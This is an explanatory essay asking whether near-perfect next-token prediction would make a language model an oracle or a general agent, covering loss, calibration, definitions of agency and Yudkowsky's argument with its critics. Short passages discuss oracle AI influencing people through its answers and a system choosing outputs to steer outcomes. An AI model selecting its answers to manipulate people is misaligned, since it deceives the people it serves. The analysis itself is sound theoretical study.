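# Whether near-perfect next-token prediction would make a language model a general agent

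## The training objective, and what "near-perfect" and "agent" mean

A language model takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers first train a neural network to predict an enormous quantity of existing writing, then adapt it to converse, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. A long-running debate in AI theory concerns what the first stage alone could produce. Human writing contains proofs, battle plans, annotated chess games and the minutes of difficult decisions, so a model predicting such text almost perfectly would, it seems, have to do the proving, planning and deciding itself. Some conclude that a good enough predictor would become an oracle, or even an agent. Others reply that the abilities an agent needs fail, or are never learned, long before prediction becomes perfect. How much the two sides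 disagree depends on what "near-perfect" and "agent" mean.

### Tokens and the prediction loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) examines models whose tokens are four or five characters long on average. One of these models has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the tokens so far and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

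A model that predicts next tokens is also a model of whole documents, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Predicting one token at a time therefore loses nothing statistically. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) says that, computation aside, this format matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

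Pretraining is the stage in which the network learns to predict. The training program shows it real text, looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that this token would have received a little more. It does this trillions of times, and the result is a base model. The score that guides the adjustments is the prediction loss: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to each actual next token. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write it, for documents x of n tokens and a model q, as

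L(q) = −E[ (1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ].

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit for a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and about 10 bits for 1/1000. If a token appears that the model gave a probability of zero, the loss is infinite, so a model should give every token some probability. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, and the unit is then the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

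The loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, not on how it computes them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person solving an equation is thinking about neither. A team at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude predicts a line break and found that the network rotates helical curves in a six-dimensional space, a very different process from looking up word frequencies. So "it only predicts the next token" describes what the network was trained to do but doesn't explain how it does it, which could involve deliberation or a large stock of shortcuts.

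### The part of the loss that training can remove

Suppose a story reads "She had missed the last bus, so she went home by", and people who write this sentence continue it in one of three ways. Let p be the true frequencies of these continuations and q the probabilities the model assigns to them.

| Next token | True frequency p | Model's probability q | Cost if it comes next | Contribution to expected loss |
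|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxi | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| train | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.5 bit |
| bike | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.25 bit |

The model's expected loss is 1.75 bits. A model whose probabilities matched the true frequencies exactly would pay 1 bit for "taxi" and 2 bits for each of the others, which averages to 1.5. Those 1.5 bits are the entropy of the continuation, written H(p), and no predictor that sees only this text can do better on average. The remaining 0.25 bit is the divergence of the model from the truth, written KL(p‖q) after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. In general,

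expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the first term depends only on the text, and that the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Training can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.25. The loss that remains for the best possible predictor is called the entropy floor.

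A model's loss does not show how much of it better prediction could remove. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, discuss a well-known test sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Any adult reader knows that "they" refers to the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of 1 bit, all of it removable. The loss is also 1 bit when a model splits its probability evenly between heads and tails in a report of a fair coin toss, but none of that loss is removable. Arora and Goyal point out that nobody can distinguish the two cases from the loss alone, and that doing so requires asking people how sure they would be of the answer.

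A floor is high when the text so far lacks information that bears on the continuation. Majumdar (2026) sorts tasks this way in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. In arithmetic or formal proof, the problem statement determines whether an answer is right. In medical diagnosis, the missing facts exist, and further tests could supply them. In creative writing, the next line depends largely on taste, which no added context determines. Even for a proof or a program, where the set of continuations that work is fixed, the per-token floor is above zero because a writer can name the variables differently or take the steps in another order.

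The floor also doesn't depend on how much computation prediction takes. Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The prompt determines the answer, so the answer's entropy is zero, but for large enough numbers no one knows an efficient way to find it. Anyone can still write such a sentence by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. No feasible predictor will reach the floor on text of this kind. Being close to the floor is therefore a much stronger condition than being as good as any machine that could be built, and it is easy to confuse the two when arguing about perfect predictors.

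Nobody knows the entropy of English, which is the lowest average loss a model could reach on English text. A model's loss gives an upper bound on this entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) obtains about 2.56 nats per token, which agrees with the estimate of 1 bit per character that Claude Shannon made by having people guess letters. But the bound keeps dropping as models see more context. Scheibner and colleagues measured four models on web text and found that the loss per character was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, whereas for poetry it did seem to level off. Their curves are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character goes to zero as the context grows without limit.

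The floor can also be estimated by extrapolation. Arora and Goyal quote a 2022 formula, fitted to many training runs, in which the loss is a constant plus two terms that shrink as the model and the amount of training text grow. The constant, a little over 1.6 nats per token, is the estimate of the floor. For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the two shrinking terms add up to about 0.25 nats. By one useful measure, that is not near the floor. Cao and Vempala consider any yes-or-no test that uses a real opening and the next k tokens to distinguish a genuine continuation from one the model wrote. If the model's average excess over the floor is ε nats per token, the test's advantage (the gap between how often it gives "yes" for the two kinds of continuation) is at most √(kε/2). With ε at 0.25, this limit reaches 1, the largest possible advantage,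 at eight tokens and guarantees nothing for longer continuations. For the formula to guarantee that no test has an advantage above 0.1 over a hundred tokens, a short paragraph, the excess can be at most 0.0002 nats per token. This is only an upper limit, so a model's text may be harder to detect than it implies. Still, proofs and plans run to hundreds of tokens, and a guarantee that covers them needs a loss very near the floor.

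A low average loss can also hide rare failures. If one token in ten thousand depends on hard reasoning, and the model assigns half its probability there to the right continuation and half to a wrong one, the failure adds a ten-thousandth of a bit to the average loss.

### Why calibration is not enough

People sometimes defend the idea of a near-perfect predictor by pointing out that base models are well calibrated, but calibration is a weak standard, though a desirable one. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which it gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability it uses. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but can't tell which days are more likely to be wet.

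Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) gives a starker example, in which rainy and dry days strictly alternate. One forecaster says 100% for each rainy day and 0% for each dry day, the other says 50% every day, and both are calibrated. If days are grouped into bins by forecast, the first forecaster's rainy and dry days fall in separate bins, while the second forecaster's days all fall in one. Foster and Hart score forecasts by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. This score is the sum of calibration error, which measures how far each bin's forecast is from its frequency of rain, and the variation in outcomes within bins. The first forecaster scores 0 on both parts, while the second scores 0 for calibration error and 0.25 for variation. The second forecaster's prediction loss is 1 bit a day, although the sequence's entropy, the lowest achievable average loss, is zero.

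Worse, a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to predict the outcomes. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats prediction as a game in which the forecaster picks a method and an adversary picks the sequence of outcomes. The adversary can defeat any deterministic method, for instance by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every low forecast precedes rain and every high one precedes sun. But a forecaster who randomises can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies arbitrarily close on any sequence.

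A simple later procedure achieves this using only the forecaster's own past record and no facts about weather. For each forecast on a grid (0%, 1%, 2% and so on), the forecaster tracks whether it has rained more or less often than stated on the days it gave that forecast. Since it can't rain less than 0% of the time or more than 100%, the grid must contain either a forecast whose tally shows no error or two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often for the lower one and too rarely for the higher one. In the second case, the forecaster chooses between the two at random. Rain would worsen one tally and improve the other, and a dry day would do the reverse. The forecaster weights the choice so that these effects cancel on average, apart from an error as small as the gap between the two forecasts.

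A language model can also be well calibrated without being a near-perfect predictor. Kalai and colleagues consider scaling up or down the probabilities of all texts that a model rates above some threshold, then renormalising. They show that the model's miscalibration at that threshold equals the slope of the loss under this adjustment. If the slope is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so a model that training can no longer improve by such easy changes will be roughly calibrated. Its loss may still be far above the entropy floor. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which is what we would expect of both mediocre and excellent predictors. Calibration about whole answers requires slightly more. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), it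 should appear when the model can tell from the question alone how its own answers would be distributed, but a model can do that without knowing the correct answer.

Accurate prediction also requires sharpness, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities move from the base rate towards 0 or 1. Sharpness isn't enough without calibration, since a forecaster can be certain and wrong every day. The prediction loss rewards both, and a model needs both to get close to the entropy floor. The argument about agency depends on the difference between calibration and sharpness. A chess predictor could be calibrated by giving each legal move the frequency with which masters play moves of that type, without working out what the position calls for. It would have to work that out to make sharp predictions that were also calibrated.

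Computer scientists have defined standards in between. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes multicalibration as requiring calibration within each of many recognisable subgroups. A rain forecaster, for example, might have to be calibrated on windy days, on Mondays and on days after a storm. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) requires that no test from a given class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities, and proves that one version of this standard is nearly equivalent to multicalibration. Even so, if half of all cases are certain to turn out one way and half the other, and no efficient procedure can tell which are which, then a forecast of 50% for every case passes all efficient tests but has a loss one full bit per case above the minimum.

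### Oracles, agents and general agency

*Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The claim about perfect predictors adds that the answers are correct, so here an oracle is a system that answers questions correctly but does not itself act on the world. Its answers still have effects, and *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that a system in a sealed box can influence people through what it tells them. A forecast of rain keeps people away from the beach, but a forecaster who predicts rain because it is likely differs from one who predicts it to keep people away.

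The second forecaster is behaving as an agent, meaning a system that selects its outputs for their expected consequences, in service of a goal. The word is also used more loosely, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) objects to how many unlike systems it now covers. A common engineering definition, found in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), requires a closed loop in which the system observes its surroundings, decides, acts and adjusts to the result. That suits people who build software, but it excludes any single call to a model, so a base model on its own would not count as an agent however well it predicted. Defining an agent by what its outputs are selected for avoids settling the dispute by definition.

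Being able to plan, having a goal, and acting on the world often go together in agents, but they don't have to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes nearly the same distinctions, using the terms intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, and treats each as a matter of degree. A program that pays the rent on the first of every month acts without planning anything. A military historian can work out the plan a general should have followed at a lost battle without wishing that side had won or having an army to command. A thermostat has something like a goal and acts, but it doesn't plan.

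Having a goal is the hardest of the three to define. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that a system has a goal when it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing has a goal by this test, but a classifier that learns only to match observed frequencies does not. The paper holds that a language model that has learned only the distribution of human text does not have one either. It adds that outside software can use such a model to pursue a goal by writing the goal into the input and carrying out whatever the model predicts a person with that goal would write. However, the paper bases its conclusion about the model alone on the training objective, and a network might in principle contain more than its objective requires.

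General agency is being able to select outputs for their consequences over long stretches and in many unfamiliar domains. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, states the aim formally. A policy π turns the task g and the history of observations and actions so far into probabilities for the next action, and a generalist agent is a single policy that makes

E over environments e and tasks g of [ Σₜ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) ]

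as large as possible, where r_g is the reward that task g attaches to taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The outer average carries the generality, since a policy that excels in one environment and fails in the rest scores poorly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, treats generality as a scale from specialised agents to ones that move between domains. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relates, their scale has five levels, and the top one covers every cognitive task that humans perform. General agency in the present sense does not need the top level, but it does need more than skill at one kind of text. A model that planned well inside chess transcripts and nowhere else would not have it.

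Today's deployed models add chain of thought and reinforcement learning to next-token prediction. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate reasoning as tokens before its answer, which lets it use many forward passes on one problem. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when they score well on a reward, whether or not they resemble existing text. When one of these models completes a day's work unaided, we can't tell from that success alone how much next-token prediction contributed.

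The question is whether training a base model until its prediction loss is very close to the entropy floor across the whole range of human writing would necessarily produce a system that chooses its outputs for their expected consequences, in pursuit of a goal, over long stretches and in many unfamiliar domains.

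## The argument that perfect prediction requires deliberation

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. (GPT is a series of language models from the company OpenAI.) If so, training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level. This is the best-known reply to the popular view that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. It doesn't by itself show that the model would become an oracle or an agent. The full argument needs four steps, reconstructed here from several authors because no one author sets out all of them.

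1. A predictor can come near the entropy floor on some texts only by solving the problem the author solved, or a harder one.
2. A system that solves such problems can serve as an oracle.
3. Such a system is, or contains, an agent.
4. Training gets close enough to the floor for step 1 to bind.

Step 1 is about deliberation problems, which are passages whose continuation a system can predict well only by working out what to conclude or do, as in a proof, a plan or a chess move.

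Yudkowsky's post defends step 1 and leaves step 4 open. He says he isn't claiming that GPTs have reached the level of his most demanding example. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It concludes that a model that can predict a physicist's new answers must be able to reason about physics, which is most of step 2. It also says that training on prediction alone would probably lead a model to steer eventually, which is a cautious form of step 3.

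The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, also supports step 1. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, janus calls something that could predict everything "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts", where a demonstrator is anyone whose behaviour it learned from. Janus adds that it might not be easy to extract its knowledge, which raises a doubt about step 2.

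Step 4 has the fewest open defenders. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, comes closest to defending it. It argues that a network whose predictions keep improving will at some point build a model of the world. Its informal evidence is that an old Llama model answered three when asked how many faces each half of a cube has after the cube is cut in two, while current models answer correctly. But current models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better prediction.

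### A list of products and their factors

Yudkowsky's first example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Suppose every prime on the page has four digits, the smaller factor comes first, and one row begins with 15861757. The page's author picked 2003 and 7919 and multiplied them. The predictor is given only the product and must assign probabilities to what follows.

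A predictor that can't factor can still narrow the options. The larger prime is below 10,000, so the smaller one must be above 1,586, and it can't exceed the square root of the product, which is just under 3,983. That range contains 299 primes. If the predictor spreads its probability evenly over them, it gives 2003 a probability of 1/299, for a loss of ln 299, or 5.7 nats. A predictor that can factor divides the product by one candidate after another until one divides it exactly. It can then put nearly all its probability on 2003, which brings its loss close to zero. If both predictors can divide, the second factor adds no loss for either, because they can calculate it from the product and the first factor.

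The gap is much larger with longer primes. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on products of two secret primes, often about 300 digits each. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ primes of that length, so guessing the first factor would incur a loss of about 700 nats. The 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier had an average excess over the floor of about 0.25 nats per token. A guesser would therefore incur as much removable loss on one RSA row as that model does over some 2,800 average tokens.

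As with Cao and Vempala's prompt about prime factors, the author has an easier job than the predictor because the author chose the primes first. If the page listed the factors before the product, a predictor would only need to multiply. The order changes the computation needed to reach the floor, but not the entropy of the whole row. If the author picks evenly among the 563,391 possible pairs of four-digit primes, the floor for a complete row is ln 563,391, or 13.2 nats. All 13.2 nats fall on whichever comes first, the product or the factors, and the floor for the other is zero.

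When the context settles the answer, step 1 is nearly true by definition. The floor on the answer's loss is then zero, and a model whose loss on it is ε nats has given the right answer a probability of e^(−ε). Suppose a model averages 0.1 nats over many such rows. Its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whenever it gives the right answer a probability of one half or less, so this can happen on at most about 14% of rows. On all the others, anyone can read the factors off its output, so a predictor this close to the floor can be used to factor numbers, however it works internally.

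The predictor need not deliberate, though. A table of 563,391 rows could list the factors of every product of two four-digit primes, and a large network could store it, but no table could cover the products of RSA-sized primes. Step 1 therefore needs two conditions that its defenders usually leave unstated. The loss has to be low on problems that weren't in the training text, and the possible problems have to be too many and too varied for stored answers or a simple shortcut to cover them. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* includes the first condition in its physics example, where the professor's answer is new.

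The other cryptographic example in Yudkowsky's post is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Computing the hash is quick, but for a good hash function the only known general way to recover the text is to guess texts, hash each one and compare the results. If the hidden text is eight random lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion candidates. Guessing uniformly among them gives a total loss of 26 nats, which a computer with time to search could reduce to zero. A language model that has to answer in a single forward pass can't do such a search. If the hidden text is an ordinary English sentence of 100 characters, Shannon's estimate of one bit per character implies roughly 2¹⁰⁰ plausible candidates, too many for any computer to search.

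Yudkowsky contrasts prediction with the training of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network can't tell from real ones. Such a generator could choose a sentence, hash it, and write the hash first. The contrast holds only when the generator writes both the hash and the sentence. If an imitator is given a hash and must write a completion that will convince a judge who can compute hashes, its task is as hard as the predictor's. So the difference in difficulty in these examples is between composing a document and continuing one that somebody else wrote.

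### Factoring and hash inversion in December 2026

AI systems have recently solved many old mathematical problems, so these two tasks may no longer be infeasible. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency urged the operators of national security systems to replace older encryption faster. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the algorithms affected or disclose their methods.

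Outsiders have therefore had to use the NSA's advice to infer what is weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that the problem lies with 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of encryption methods that doesn't rely on factoring. He notes that the advisory doesn't call out RSA and accepts it, with products of 3,072 bits, as a stopgap, though he says only that RSA "might" be fine. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), infers that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, or that they may have proved it is inherently hard.

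Others are less sure. Torpey (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* that the head of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, told people to assume that the discoveries affect RSA too, while cryptographers thought the danger might be overstated. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, int08h (2026) quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer had warned staff about using the company's AI for research in several fields, including integer factorisation. This is evidence that people are worried about factoring, but not that anyone has found a method.

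There is even less evidence that anyone can invert hashes. In the passage Valsorda quotes, none of the algorithms the NSA tells operators to look out for is a hash function. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on the digital signature scheme HAWK and on a shortened version of the cipher AES, which are not hash functions either.

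As of early December 2026, nobody has published a practical way to factor RSA-sized numbers on an ordinary computer or to invert a good hash function, and nobody has published a proof that no such way exists. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA, but Bellovin notes that predictions of when or whether anyone will build one vary widely.

Whether a fast factoring method exists matters little to the argument. If someone finds one, factoring becomes one more problem that a predictor might learn to solve. If none exists, step 1 still holds for these lists, but no model will ever get near the floor on them, so they can't help to establish step 4. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion used RSA to argue that nobody had given a reason to expect existing architectures to come close to perfect prediction. Another replied that a system doesn't need to reverse hashes to be dangerous. Yudkowsky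 says that GPT obviously won't succeed with large primes and that the list only illustrates the principle. The examples that matter for real training are those where the answer is hard but possible to find.

### Text that reports on the world, and text that reports on a mind

Much writing records things that its authors didn't have to foresee. Yudkowsky mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers. A researcher reads a result off an instrument, but a predictor that has seen only the introduction and methods has to forecast it.

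AGI Friday gives a more detailed example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write down what they see, such as a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later has a fever. They don't need a theory of the disease to write these notes, but a predictor would predict the notes better if it had one.

How much the theory improves the prediction depends on what other notes are available. With a thousand earlier cases of coughing bat farmers, a predictor could count how many developed a fever and use that frequency. The theory helps with patients unlike any in the earlier notes, such as a child who has never been near a bat but whose mother cleans the sheds. A predictor can handle this patient if it has worked out that the illness passes from person to person, but not by counting cases alone. So even here, the predictor needs to reason only when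 it has no similar cases to draw on.

The material accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a student interviewing an old physics professor, who considers a question in silence and then answers. The transcript contains the question and the answer but not the thinking in between. To predict the answer, a model has to work out how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how that knowledge applies. According to the argument, a model that can do this for an answer no one has given before can reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

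This is convincing as a claim about the content of the answer, as long as the model succeeds across many questions and not by luck on one. But the content may be a small part of what there is to predict. Suppose the answer is 50 tokens long, and a predictor given the professor's conclusion would still face 1.2 nats of uncertainty per token about the wording, or 60 nats in all. Suppose also that a model ignorant of physics assigns equal probability to three possible conclusions. Its ignorance adds ln 3, or 1.1 nats, to its loss. The model is then within 2% of the floor for the passage, though it understands none of the physics. Step 1 therefore applies only if the loss is near the floor on the few tokens that reveal the professor's conclusion.

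Yudkowsky also paraphrases a more general claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text is learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". This helps to explain why the examples vary so much, since the process behind a text may be a multiplication, an epidemic or a physicist's train of thought. Taken literally, the claim is stronger than step 1 needs, because a predictor has to capture a process only as far as the process leaves traces in text. For example, if the author of a weather diary used a thermometer that read two degrees too high, a perfect predictor of the diary would forecast the faulty readings. If nothing else in the text revealed the fault, the predictor could not learn the true temperatures and would not need to. The prediction loss does not distinguish between processes that produce exactly the same text.

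### Hours of work and other people's mistakes

An author may also have had far more time than the predictor gets. Yudkowsky points out that people write articles and poems over hours or days, while GPT-4 has to predict each word in the number of steps its layers allow, which he puts at perhaps 200. His example is a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write. One commenter objected that people do rap on the fly, but the argument still holds for a legal contract or a chess analysis. Finished text also leaves out drafts and failed attempts, so a model predicting a proof has to favour the approach that worked without any record of the ones that didn't.

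The comparison somewhat exaggerates the predictor's disadvantage. A model makes a fresh prediction at every token and sees everything the author has written up to that point. Someone who writes 500 words in an hour averages about seven seconds a word. The difficulty is that this effort is uneven. A detective novelist may spend a week deciding who committed the murder and then write the clues quickly. A predictor that reads the first clue would gain from working out the same plot, but it has only one forward pass to do so.

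Predicting mistakes takes a different kind of extra ability. Suppose a pupil who always forgets to carry adds 47 and 38 and writes 75. The pupil has only followed a faulty procedure, but someone who predicts the 75 has to know both how addition works and how this pupil gets it wrong. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes that person's errors, though she is less prone to error herself. This supports the claim that a predictor can be more able than the people it predicts, but it also creates a difficulty for step 2, because the prediction loss rewards the model for writing 75.

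A predictor of all human writing also needs broad ability. It has to predict both a professor who knows physics and a pupil who adds by a faulty method, and it first has to infer from the text which of them is speaking. Yudkowsky holds that identifying the speaker precisely can be harder than saying what the speaker says.

A model can also predict a text with less reasoning than its author needed to write it. A paper may report ten years of research, but if its abstract states the finding, a model that has read the abstract can predict much of the results section from that statement. Similarly, newspapers put the outcome in the headline, and a general's memoirs may describe a victory before explaining the plan that led to it. The amount of reasoning that went into human writing is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a predictor must redo.

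### When the context does not settle the answer

More ability helps only if the context contains information that helps predict what follows. Consider a drug trial report with no abstract, which will say either that the drug worked or that it didn't. Suppose the best possible prediction from the text before the results gives these outcomes probabilities of 80% and 20%. The expected loss on the outcome is then at least 0.50 nats. A predictor that knows no pharmacology and gives each outcome a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 nats. Perfect command of the subject therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.19 nats. Further thought can't remove the remaining 0.50, because the result depends on how particular patients responded, which isn't in the text yet.

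In one example from Yudkowsky's post, a person who is asked for random words effortlessly says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has posted online, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word would be 1.6 nats, about 12 nats lower than the 13.8 of a predictor that gave the word one chance in a million.

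But such a mind would be calibrated only if the speaker's history really makes "mongo" that likely, and nobody knows whether it does. If the choice of word depends on a passing state of the speaker's brain that left no trace in anything they wrote, the lowest achievable loss on that word is high, and even the best predictor would do hardly better than the guesser. Yudkowsky explicitly says of this example that he is not suggesting GPTs can already do this. The example shows what the objective would reward if the speaker's earlier writing contained the necessary information, but it gives no reason to think that it does.

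Factoring lists are unusual in that anyone can check that the answer was determined. When a model is uncertain about a jury's verdict or the next move in a negotiation, it is hard to tell whether a better reasoner would be more certain, so it is also hard to say how much ordinary writing consists of deliberation problems. Step 1 requires only that *some* text works like the factoring list, which the arithmetic above establishes. How common such text is matters for step 4, because training puts little pressure on a model to develop an ability that lowers the loss on very few tokens.

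### "Harder than being an actual human"

The most criticized sentence in Yudkowsky's post comes near the end, where he calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is "harder than being an actual human". He adds that it would therefore be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in the LessWrong discussion that the comparison looked like a "type error", because a task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. Paul Christiano (2023), another safety researcher, made a related objection in a comment, writing that the difficulty of perfect prediction means little for a model that is far from achieving it.

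The task of being human has no obvious ceiling either. Astral Codex Ten describes a theory in neuroscience that the brain, too, learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. To predict perfectly what one will see over the next hour, one would have to foresee the weather, the traffic and what other people will do. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post made the same point without the neuroscience, arguing that more intelligent people are better at the task of being human, however one defines it, so human intelligence isn't the limit on how well it can be done.

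Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant to compare the two tasks at perfect performance, and agreed that such a claim would be "just false". He was addressing people who think that a model trained to imitate human text has no use for abilities that humans lack. Another reader took the sentence to mean that predicting text is harder than being human only as well as humans actually are, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. Most of the critics accept that version of the claim. Kulveit, for example, agrees that the task of predicting text doesn't imply that what a model learns must stop at the human level.

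This reading gives little support to the inference about how GPTs think. As the reviewer observed, a different training task is enough to show that models will think differently from people, and it hardly matters whether the task is also harder. The narrower claim is also true of many tasks that nobody regards as a route to general intelligence. The reader whose paraphrase Yudkowsky endorsed gave chess and calculating the digits of pi as examples. Both leave room for improvement far beyond human ability, but a program that excels at either can do nothing else. Text contains a wider range of problems, so a case for generality has to rest on that range and on how much of it training forces a model to master.

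## Whether a perfect predictor would answer questions as an oracle

If training brought a model down to the entropy floor on human writing, the divergence KL(p‖q) would be zero, so the model's probabilities would match the frequencies with which real documents continue. The model would then follow a question with whatever people tend to write after it, and people are often wrong, joking or as ignorant as the person asking. Typing in a question would therefore not reliably produce a correct answer, contrary to the claim in step 2 that such a model could serve as an oracle.

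### Where prediction and truth part

Suppose that people who complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" write Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over ten cities, including these two, has a loss of 3.3 bits. Training lowers the loss and raises the probability of Canberra. If the model reaches 95% for Canberra and 5% for Sydney, its loss is 1.35 bits. The lowest possible loss is 0.88 bits, which the model can reach only by lowering Canberra back to 70%. At first, better prediction makes the right answer more probable because most people write true things most of the time. After that, prediction improves partly by matching how often people get things wrong.

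A user can fix this by writing the question as an atlas entry. Atlases nearly always give Canberra as Australia's capital, and a perfect predictor's probabilities reflect that, so it will nearly always complete the entry correctly. This works only if there is some kind of document whose writers reliably know the answer.

No such document exists for an unsolved problem. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The continuation began by regretting that no single solution exists, then discussed goals and ethics in general terms. This is a good prediction, since a document with that title written today would not contain a solution. OpenAI had also trained this version on human feedback, but Hubinger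 and colleagues saw signs of the same prediction in a base model. Even if a model had worked out the solution, it would have to reply in much the same way to keep its loss at the floor, because its knowledge would not change what today's authors write.

### What text leaves open

As with the weather diary and its faulty thermometer, different states of the world can produce the same text, so there are things that even a perfect predictor could not know. Suppose a town's records show that people who drink from a certain well die young, and that the same people are the poorest in town. Either the water (H₁) or poverty (H₂) may be killing them. By Bayes' rule,

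P(H₁ | text) / P(H₂ | text) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(text | H₁) / P(text | H₂)].

If both hypotheses make the records equally probable, the last factor is 1, and an ideal reasoner ends with the same odds it started with. More records of the same kind won't help. Closing the well for a year would help, but a predictor can't do that.

This limit is less severe because human writing describes many drug trials, engineering failures and laboratory results, which carry the information that experiments produce. The limit still applies to questions for which nobody has done the deciding experiment or written down the result.

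Real models can also miss a cause that the data would reveal. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues. They gave an AI model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping that it would arrive at the law of gravity. The model did learn something, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Because this model was far from perfect, the result doesn't show how a perfect predictor would behave, but it does count against assuming that a model that predicts fairly well has found the true explanation.

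### The closure of human knowledge

Janus's essay *Simulators* argues for a much higher limit on what a model can learn from a body of text, one set by the structure that all the text together implies rather than by its most capable author. For example, a thousand ships' logs might each record how far one vessel drifted off course. None of the captains knows the shape of the ocean current, but it can be worked out from the logs together, and a predictor that had done so would predict the next log better.

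Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, describes two such ceilings in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The deductive closure of human knowledge is everything that follows from combining things people already know. If one article reports that an acid dissolves a mineral, and another reports that a beetle secretes the acid, the deductive closure includes the fact that the beetle can dissolve the mineral, even if nobody has written it down. The inductive closure adds the general rules that one could infer from known cases, whatever follows from those rules, any further rules that these results suggest, and so on.

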